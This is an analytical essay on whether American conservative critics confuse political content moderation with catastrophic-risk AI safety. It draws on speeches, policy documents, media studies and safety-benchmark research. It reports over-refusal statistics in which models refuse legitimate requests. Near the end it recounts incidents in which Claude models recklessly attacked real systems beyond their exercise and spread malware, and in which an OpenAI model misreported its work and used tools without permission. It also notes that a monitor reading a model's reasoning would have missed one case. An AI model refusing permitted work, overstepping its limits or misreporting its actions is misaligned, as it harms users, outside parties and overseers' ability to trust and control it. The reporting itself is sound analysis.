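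Anthropic had been involved in state regulation, opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and supporting SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols. But that requirement does not restrict what a chatbot may say.

Sacks's evidence of "woke AI" in state law came from Colorado. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he criticises the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he says makes it illegal for an AI model to have a "disparate impact", meaning a worse effect on a protected group. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes him as saying that woke AI was "the whole point" of the law. His worry is reasonable, because a developer liable for unequal results may adjust its model's answers to make them equal. But Colorado's law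 is about bias mitigation, and none of these remarks link it to Anthropic or to warnings of catastrophe.

The charge of regulatory capture has support outside the right, and it doesn't depend on Colorado. 404 Media notes that many critics of the AI industry also think frightening predictions make the companies seem more important and help them influence regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the biggest developers. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, though it doesn't rule out other commercial motives.

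Amodei also said that studies had not found Anthropic's models to be unusually biased. Stray and colleagues' later results support this. The gap between liberal and conservative approval was 0.06 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT. Anthropic warns of catastrophe more than most companies do, so if the warnings were a cover for a political slant, we might expect Claude to have a larger gap than its rivals.

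By August 2026 Sacks was arguing more about power. Fortune (2026) reports that he dismissed the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, and said that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". People who fear that one company or government will control such systems can agree with him that they shouldn't be centralized, whatever they think about how chatbots' speech is moderated.

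Andreessen questions the motives of the people giving the warnings. He says some want to seem important, some are paid to be "doomers", and the movement resembles an apocalyptic cult. The last two accusations don't fit together well, because members of a cult usually believe what it teaches. A salary is also weak evidence of bad motives, since cancer specialists earn a living from a danger they warn about.

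He has a better argument about the danger itself. He writes that AI is "math – code – computers", so it can't want to kill anyone, and that people who say it might have no testable hypothesis. If he is right, the warnings are mistaken, but the people giving them could still be sincere. Reward hacking also shows that a program can pursue a score in ways its developers never intended without being alive, and researchers can test for that.

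The history is also evidence against the claim that anyone invented the warnings to justify speech rules. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were working on the dangers of advanced AI long before the public encountered rules on what ChatGPT could say, and in Andreessen's own account, the fear of extinction came first.

A company could still exploit an old and sincere fear for a new purpose, as in the story of the Baptists and bootleggers. To show that this has happened with speech, critics would need an example of a company or official using the danger of extinction to justify a rule about political opinions. Vance, Cochrane, Andreessen, Sacks and The Dossier don't provide one in these texts.

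Companies also have little need for such a pretext. They can already decide what their own chatbots say, and Google explained Gemini's pictures without mentioning extinction. Out of Control lists several ordinary reasons why companies restrict outputs: business customers don't want an embarrassing product, a false statement about a real person can lead to a lawsuit, and activists and politicians complain.

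Some of the best evidence of political bias comes from people who worry about catastrophe. Most of the researchers who compared answers about Christianity and Islam work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, helped fund Stray and colleagues' survey. These groups don't speak for the companies, but they would be unlikely to publish or fund research that exposes a progressive slant if they wanted to hide it.

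## Do conservative critics tell them apart?

People who want separate names for content moderation and catastrophic-risk research often worry that conservatives will mistake the research for speech policing and attack it. A clearer name might protect the research if critics are confused, but it would achieve little if they know the difference and object anyway.

The simplest test is whether a critic mentions both subjects and treats them as different. By that test, critics on the American right follow four patterns:

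- They say "safety" without indicating which kind they mean, or put both kinds in one list.
- They see two subjects and accuse other people of merging them on purpose.
- They see two subjects and call one a pretext for the other.
- They oppose political speech rules and also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Several of the best-known critics have drawn the distinction clearly at least once, including some who blurred it on other occasions.

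### One word for both

In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He didn't say whether he meant safety from offensive answers or from catastrophe.

Five months later, Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR report, described a growing complaint among Trump's supporters that "safety guardrails end up censoring conservative views". The words are the reporter's. A conservative who objects to a "safety guardrail" after a chatbot refuses to tell a joke isn't necessarily confusing the two meanings of "safety", because OpenAI also used "safety mitigations" for the measures that made ChatGPT refuse requests.

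A critic's claim about one kind of work would be better evidence of confusion if it were true only of the other kind. Andreessen made such a claim in a 2023 essay when he credited the term "AI alignment" to the wrong camp, but he separated the two worries in the same essay.

Four months later, he listed both as one campaign against technology. He presumably still knew the difference, so the list is poor evidence of what he understood. All the evidence about what critics think has this problem, because public statements don't reliably show what the speaker understands. A politician who conflates the two subjects may be confused or in a hurry, or may have noticed that a vague accusation can be used against more targets.

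### "The purposeful confusion of terms"

Mike Solana is a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and writes the newsletter Pirate Wires. Albergotti describes him as a frequent critic of content moderation by big technology companies. In March 2024, two weeks after Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people, Solana told Albergotti that "the purposeful confusion of terms here is totally absurd".

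Solana said there was obviously a difference between protecting human civilisation and deciding how many women in headscarves should appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. He thought confusing the two helped people who were "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and good at getting their way in bureaucracies.

At least one hostile critic could tell the kinds of AI safety apart at the height of the Gemini affair, when they were easiest to confuse. He and Yudkowsky have very different worries about AI, but in the same article they suspected much the same people.

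Solana's distinction between the two meanings is stronger than his explanation of how they became confused. He offered no example of anyone planning the confusion, and people can benefit from confusion they didn't plan. AI companies had already merged the meanings before most of the campaigning for a broad definition began.

### Calling one a pretext for the other

Conservative critics who call concern about catastrophic risk a pretext for content moderation are telling the two apart, though they may be wrong about motives. The title of The Dossier's essay contrasts them, describing the AI safety movement as being about "thought control, not runaway superintelligence". Sacks's 2025 charge that Anthropic had a hidden "Woke AI" agenda also depends on the difference.

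By September 2026, some of the same people were still alleging that the warnings were a cover, but now for electoral and commercial interests. According to Basu's Axios article *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks portrayed the warnings as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

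The conservative Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* is similarly suspicious of an employee who left Anthropic with a dire prediction. It points out that he had been there only a short time and had no impressive technical background, yet announced his departure through an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal. It concludes that he "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind". His short stay is weak evidence that he planned to quit, though it is a fair reason to discount his expertise.

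### Opposing speech rules and fearing catastrophe

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave a talk in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, where Vance had spoken in earlier years. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. Miller, who describes himself as a conservative, posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

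He argued that artificial superintelligence would ruin five things national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction, estimating the probability that superintelligence would wipe out humanity at well over 50%, and said that nobody knew how to align present models with human interests.

Miller then said that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he would spend the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. In that part he complained about political slant, asking what values AI companies would train into the superintelligent tutors of the future and predicting "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". He therefore treated indoctrination as a separate danger from extinction, one that would arise only if humanity survived.

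He was less careful to distinguish between the people involved. He accused a broad group of treating superintelligence as a god, including "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible, and "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, many of whom share his fear of extinction.

In the comments, Kaj_Sotala said he had expected to like an attempt to find common ground with conservatives on AI safety. But he thought the talk demonised much of the AI safety community and would lead sympathetic listeners to discount the people who knew most about the technical problem. Miller replied that technical safety work was "often little more than safety-washing" by companies that kept building more powerful systems. Like critics who call safety a cover for censorship, he was calling it a cover, but for reckless development.

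Miller reported that the talk went well at the conference, with good questions, follow-up from conservative media and many useful conversations. But the audience could have enjoyed a speech against Silicon Valley without accepting the part about extinction. The conference programme is better evidence that the organisers treated extinction risk and censorship as different subjects, since Mike Benz gave a separate talk on AI and censorship.

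One follow-up was an interview with Joe Allen of War Room, the programme run by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Around the same time, Allen interviewed Nate Soares of MIRI about the risk of extinction. War Room's audience has reason to dislike content moderation, because YouTube removed the programme's channel in January 2021. Allen also wrote *Dark Aeon* (2023), a book against transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to exceed human limits. But the case for placing him in this group is partly circumstantial, because interviewing someone doesn't mean agreeing with them.

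Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has introduced bills on both content moderation and catastrophic AI risk. In 2019 he proposed ending large social media companies' legal immunity for users' posts unless they could show that their moderation was politically neutral. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a government testing programme before release. The dangers it lists include systems escaping human control and adversaries using them as weapons.

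Hawley supports some rules on what chatbots may say. A month later, he and Blumenthal proposed a ban on offering minors AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. He objects to political moderation, as Vance did in Paris.

A year later, more conservatives were worrying publicly about catastrophe. Luke Nicastro (2026) wrote in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an article for The American Conservative, that the end of civilisation had become "a little more thinkable". He reported that Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington the day before. They appeared together even though they would probably disagree about what a chatbot should say about immigration.

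### The Action Plan and the order against "woke AI"

Official documents are a better test than speeches and social media posts, because officials have time to decide how to classify each issue. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, and Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

The order is about the content of models' output. It bars federal agencies from buying chatbots that show partisan bias, which it associates with diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". It has no provisions on biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. It mentions nuclear war only in an anecdote about a chatbot's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent such a war.

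The order calls these ideologies "an existential threat to reliable AI", Michigan Public reports. In the debate over catastrophic risk, an existential threat is a threat to humanity, but the order uses the phrase for a threat to the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The echo may be deliberate, or the phrase may just be a common exaggeration. Vice President Harris had also stretched the word "existential" in her London speech.

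The Action Plan is more informative because it covers both subjects. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) describes two instructions from its section on free speech and American values. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Federal agencies are to buy language models only from developers who ensure that the models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

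The plan has separate sections on weapons, hacking and control. In one, the White House recommends testing the most capable models for their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In another, it recommends screening people who order synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a pathogen. In a third, it proposes research on understanding and controlling models, because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It justifies this research mainly by the need for dependable AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so the proposal falls short of what people who fear human extinction want.

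A single document from the Trump administration therefore does distinguish between the two kinds of AI safety. Even the instruction to revise the framework depends on that distinction, because someone has to decide which risks are political enough to remove.

The plan separates the two concerns less completely in assigning the work. It gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American AI Safety Institute, a leading part in testing models for national security risks, and also asks it to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. One office would therefore study both pathogens and political opinions. Albergotti had warned against that arrangement, although the opinions in this case are China's.

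News coverage was sometimes less precise than the documents. Michigan Public calls the framework "federal guidelines for AI safety", although its official title refers to risk management. A listener could have concluded that Trump was removing diversity from AI safety, but the plan doesn't describe it that way.

Brookings points to a different confusion in the administration's policy, between two kinds of bias mitigation. AI systems have produced discriminatory results in hiring, health care and housing, and Brookings asks whether developers who try to fix them might now lose federal contracts for being "woke". An official who treats fair job references and diverse pictures of engineers as equally "woke" may still know that neither has anything to do with bioweapons.

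Some complaints about slant don't involve safety. Around the same time, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to compare the last five presidents on antisemitism. In the passages that Brookings quotes, Bailey accuses the chatbots of disregarding "objective historical facts", a complaint about accuracy and politics that he makes without using the word "safety".

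### AI risk on Fox News

Most conservatives hear about AI from the media, not from policy documents. Sakina Hansen studied how Fox News, the largest conservative news outlet in the United States, has discussed AI's risks since ChatGPT's release. The study's title begins with the quotation "Woke AI is a big threat to free speech" (Hansen, 2026).

Hansen used a form of discourse analysis designed for the study. Discourse analysts examine how speakers frame a subject, such as who they present as a threat and who they expect to deal with it. Hansen found that Fox mainly presented AI risk as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals must take responsibility for. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism, and argues that it limits which kinds of regulation viewers see as legitimate.

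Neither extinction nor loss of control is one of the three main themes. If the finding is right, Fox's audience has heard a good deal about political bias as a danger in its own right, which is different from confusing it with catastrophe. A viewer who knows AI risk mainly as left-wing bias might assume that "AI safety" means more of that bias, but the study analyses broadcasts and articles and doesn't measure what viewers believe.

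The study has other limits. Identifying frames depends partly on interpretation, so another researcher might group the same material differently. Hansen also has a stated political aim, to promote a way of talking about AI that centres on "human flourishing", and the claim that Fox's coverage is an attempt to "reconstruct capitalism" goes well beyond describing its themes. Because the study covers only one network, it can't show how far that network's habits are peculiar to conservatives.

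*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of coverage in six countries, compared outlets of different political leanings. Right-leaning outlets reported the risk that governments would use AI to "push a leftist agenda" or remove conservative thought from the internet, and presented this as a threat to free speech. They also complained that models recommended left-leaning news sources. This fits Hansen's finding about "the Left" and suggests that it isn't unique to Fox.

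*American Paranoia* (2024), a post on the CaMP Anthropology blog, found less difference. It revisited historian Richard Hofstadter's 1964 essay on the "paranoid style", which he associated with the American right, and concluded that Fox News and The New York Times both wrote about AI in a deeply paranoid way. The two comparisons are compatible, since outlets can be equally fearful about different things.

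### The autumn 2026 dispute over slowing AI

The autumn 2026 dispute over slowing AI was a more direct test, because the proposals were almost entirely about catastrophe. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 30 November Amodei followed it with more specific proposals, none of which would regulate what chatbots say about politics. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarise them as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. They would also let the government block training or releases.

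The best-known conservative objections were about things other than censorship, though a critic who thought AI safety was really about censorship could still have objected on those grounds.

On 14 September, Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He compared the fears to the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change. Stan (2026), writing for The Next Web, reports that Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported him. Fourteen months earlier Trump had attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, but the September posts quoted in these reports are plainly about machines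 destroying humanity.

*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative news site the Washington Free Beacon, argued that cooperating with China on a slowdown would give up the American lead. It also attacked Amodei as a moralising phoney and quoted Sacks's advice that companies that wanted to stop should just stop. Sacks told them not to pretend that they needed antitrust exemptions to "form a cartel", or a regulator that would override their liability for faulty products.

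In the same post, Sacks wrote, "The market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways." He mentioned a July cyberattack in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and said that making models more reliable after that was good business. "Call it alignment if you want," he added. Reliability in this sense is close to what alignment researchers mean by the word, and it has nothing to do with progressive opinions. Sacks had used the term "Woke AI" in 2025, but in September 2026 he described the technical problem without mentioning it.

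His main objection to the November proposals was again "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report that he said large companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, especially if they sold a single family of models, but businesses that ran many small custom models could not. His point about cost is serious, though safety advocates have long answered that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

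Sacks and Trump both opposed the slowdown, but their arguments are hard to reconcile. Sacks thought the rules would protect the big companies, whereas Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump was right about the effect, the rules would be a very poor way for those leaders to capture a market.

Republicans in Congress also complained about tone. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes an October letter in which Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio criticised Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis of Utah said AI leaders were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell the technology's value to the public. Neither remark is about censorship, and Moreno, if anything, wanted an AI executive to say less.

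Trump called catastrophic AI a hoax, but officials in his administration still wanted to hear promptly when models did something dangerous, and some were annoyed that Anthropic had told them too little. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. One official told Curi that Anthropic was "hiding the ball", while the company said it had briefed the White House once its reviews were complete.

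Nicastro noticed that the White House and its allies had also begun to blame scepticism about AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the research on catastrophic risk. This is an accusation of hidden influence, like Solana's and like Sacks's earlier one about "Woke AI", but this time it was aimed at people who worry about extinction rather than those who work on diversity.

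Some critics may have privately thought of the proposals as another form of speech control and chosen arguments about money or China because those were more persuasive. A few weeks of public statements can't rule that out, and other conservatives may have raised censorship in less prominent places. But the best-known opponents mostly didn't call Amodei's plan "woke", though they had every opportunity to do so.

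Some critics of capitalism agree with Sacks about regulatory capture. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper critical of what it calls techno-capitalism, argues that stories of catastrophe can help justify licences and costly compliance rules that favour established companies over small developers and open-source competitors. Sacks would be unlikely to share its other complaints, such as that these stories distract people from exploited workers and strained power grids. Renaming AI safety would not answer the objection they share, because licences would cost small companies just as much.

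## Is it the same work?

Evidence can partly settle whether work on bias, offensive speech and catastrophe has enough in common to belong together. Researchers have studied how models refuse, what the standard safety tests measure and who writes papers with whom. The overlap is large in training and much smaller elsewhere.

### One training process and its mistakes

The same training teaches a model to refuse requests for insults and requests for help with weapons, so a better way of turning a written policy into training examples should improve how the model handles both. A jailbreak that gets past this training may also work for both kinds of request.

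Training also leads to the same kind of mistake in both areas. A model learns from examples what harmful requests look like, so it sometimes refuses a harmless request that resembles them, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal.

Strictness and over-refusal tend to go together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method from exam design to analyse how up to 192 models answered the prompts in eight safety benchmarks. The method treats each model as a student and each prompt as an exam question. A model's chance of passing depends on how far its ability exceeds the prompt's difficulty, multiplied by how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones.

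Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also tended to do well on a similar set called SORRY-Bench. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But these models tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two tests were between −0.67 and −0.77. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that all three tests measure one trait, "refusal strictness", with OR-Bench-Hard measuring it in reverse. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in 53 models on a different collection of benchmarks.

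This fits the idea that a model learns a general level of caution along with rules about particular subjects. But it doesn't prove that idea, because a benchmark's total score combines requests on many subjects. A company that is strict about weapons may have separately decided to be strict about slurs.

How often current models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test, but 15.2 to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Models seldom refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each model. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did, though the older GPT-4o refused 2% of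 the questions in Zulu.

Models vary widely in how often they refuse research questions that touch on dangerous biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions with nearly the same wording. The target is an ordinary human protein in one version, a protein from a serious pathogen in another, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the third. All 141 prompts were meant to be legitimate research questions. Nineteen models received each prompt five times, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Since a third of the prompts were about ordinary human proteins, the strictest model must have refused more than four-fifths of those.

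Models that refused more often didn't always show better judgement. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how well it separated the riskiest versions from the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at catching the riskiest prompts. The scoring is debatable, because it rewards a model for refusing research that the benchmark itself treats as legitimate. But the results suggest that a model can be stricter without refusing more harmless requests.

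Some of these refusals no longer come from the shared training. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 left 23.6% of the harmless prompts unanswered, and a separate classifier caused nearly three-quarters of those refusals. In the biology study, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the refusals came from the company's access system, not from the model's response to each request. A developer can loosen such a filter without changing how the model responds to a request for an offensive joke.

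### What the benchmarks test

Benchmark designers do not agree on whether fairness is part of safety. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes two then-popular collections of tests. TrustLLM had separate categories for safety and fairness, whereas DecodingTrust covered eight "dimensions of safety" and included a test for unfair predictions about people's incomes.

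The eight benchmarks in the exam-style study give a rough idea of what a collection of safety tests contains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts that had no usable answers or on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067:

| What the prompts test | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,732 | 54% |
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 | 26% |
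| Avoiding common misconceptions | 817 | 16% |
| Handling requests whose harm depends on context | 200 | 4% |

About four-fifths of the prompts test whether a model refuses too little or too much, which is the core of content moderation. None of the eight benchmarks tests for bias or for whether a model cheats on a long task.

Desai and colleagues used a wider selection of 39 safety benchmarks in seven groups: refusal, over-refusal, recognising unsafe content, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. To save computing time, they left out every test that needed more than one exchange with the model. That is reasonable for a large comparison, but it excludes most situations in which a model could mislead its user about work that took hours.

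The harmful requests range from insults to weapons, but the usual scoring is pass-or-fail, so a model loses as much for writing an insult as for helping with a chemical weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, using a definition of safety about as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Of these, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

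Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Such requests made up about 0.14% of a large sample of real conversations, so the model would produce this material for roughly 7 of every 100,000 queries. A company might accept that rate for insults, but it would be alarming for instructions that could kill thousands of people. Even the corrected figure is therefore of little use without an estimate of how bad each failure would be.

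The review also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested only for risks that their designers had already identified, with prompts written in advance. This works fairly well for slurs and stereotypes, because people know what those look like, but less well when a model finds a new way to cheat.

### "Safetywashing" and what followed it

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group led by the Center for AI Safety, examined whether safety tests measured anything apart from general ability. The group worried that a company could train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in safety scores as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

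They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale, and each model's score was its weighted total, with the tests weighted so that the models differed as much as possible. This weighted combination, known as the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. A higher score on any safety test means a safer model.

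| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | How good the answers seem to a grader | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Different decisions for different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks | −31.4% |
| BBQ, questions without an answer | Stereotypes | −37.3% |
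| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose closely in line with model capability. Scores on most bias tests didn't, and safety scores for weapons knowledge fell sharply as models improved, because a model that can answer more biology questions can also answer more of the dangerous ones. An overall "safety score" that averaged these tests would combine scores that move in opposite directions, so a company could raise it while its models became more useful to someone planning an attack.

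The tests at the top of the table may still have value despite the study's findings. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is less likely to hurt someone, even if it improved only because it was bigger. Ren and colleagues want to limit "AI safety" to goals that researchers can separate from general ability in the data. This is a sensible way to decide where safety researchers should spend their time, since bigger models may solve the other problems anyway. But it is strange as a definition of safety, because a problem would drop out of the field as soon as larger models began to solve it.

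They also noticed that papers by well-known safety researchers or company safety teams often count as safety research by default. They called the decision about what counts "often sociological rather than scientific".

Later studies used newer models, and their results were mostly less clear. Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Tests of reasoning or knowledge generally did, but tests of refusal, bias and recognising unsafe content often didn't. For some pairs the correlation was negative, so models that ranked higher on one test tended to rank lower on the other. A model's results for gender bias and racial bias on the same test were more alike than its results for gender bias on two different tests, so the design of a test mattered more than which group it covered.

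BBQ, the test with the question about the forgetful person at a book club, is often the only measure of bias in the system cards that companies publish for recent models. But Desai and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on BBQ followed its results on reasoning tests more closely than its results on other bias tests. A model can give the stereotyped answer because it is biased, or because it fails to infer that the story doesn't give enough information to answer the question. Desai and colleagues don't blame the test designers for all the disagreement between bias tests, since bias may not be a single thing that one number could measure.

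The exam-style study found that a single "safety" trait explained 47% of the differences between models, while three traits explained 77%. How readily a model refused was almost unrelated to whether it repeated misconceptions (a correlation of 0.01).

Tests for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three of these tests. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which scores how little of a harmful task a model completes. On R-Judge, in which models review records of what other agents did, the same model correctly judged only 4% of the harmless records safe. A weak model can also do well on AgentHarm by trying to cause harm and failing, because the score doesn't depend on whether it refused. On R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe"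 would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues did find one strong link, between doing well on AgentHarm and resisting jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is more evidence that such compliance is a fairly consistent trait, though the finding doesn't extend to everything people call safety.

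### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, which suggests that most researchers don't study both bias and catastrophe. That may be a sign that the two are separate subjects, but the figure depends on how Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms taken from surveys of the two fields. In a trial, this search let through about half of the unrelated papers, so they had a language model read the title and abstract of each match and discard those that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its matched terms that were safety terms. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

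Authors were labelled by the terms in the papers they had written. The method therefore creates part of the division, because co-authors share the terms of their joint papers and so are more likely to get the same label.

The word lists also split content moderation between safety and ethics. "Jailbreaking", "guardrails" and "safety filters" were safety terms, while "hate speech" and "content moderation" were ethics terms. The instructions for the language model included a new method for reducing harmful output as an example of safety research. A paper about training a chatbot not to write slurs could therefore have been classified as either. The study is decent evidence that people who work on fairness seldom write papers with people who work on the technical control of models. It can't show whether researchers who study catastrophic risk also work on content moderation, because its safety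 category includes much of both.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two groups depend on a few people to connect them. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, fewer than 50 people, appeared on 58.0% of these chains. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence exists because a few prolific people hold almost any network of co-authors together.

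Safety and ethics researchers are modestly further apart than chance would predict. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were assigned at random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

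Conference papers are also a poor guide to companies, where many of the people who write chatbot policies and build filters rarely publish.

### Two failures in 2026

Training and testing for refusals did little to prevent two of the most serious safety failures that companies disclosed in 2026, neither of which was related to offensive speech.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which the model's job was to break into a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

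In July Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated. It later decided it had put too much trust in what the models wrote. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

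Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had shown biased reasoning by discounting evidence that would have required them to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

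The request was legitimate, so a stricter policy on harmful requests wouldn't have addressed the problem. Companies run such exercises to find out what their models can do, and they turn off the usual cybersecurity filters when they do. The problem arose because the models misjudged their situation over many hours of work. A model that refuses every request for slurs or help with pathogens could still make the same mistake.

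Even so, some of the tools overlap. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth, because those filters stop cyberattacks whatever reason the model gives. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning would have led it to classify everything as unreal. The company couldn't find a single cause in its training, but adding more alignment exercises to the later stages reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Developers use the same general method, rewarding better behaviour, to train refusals, but they need different exercises and a different way of recognising success.

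In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in this test, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system.

The other failure led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

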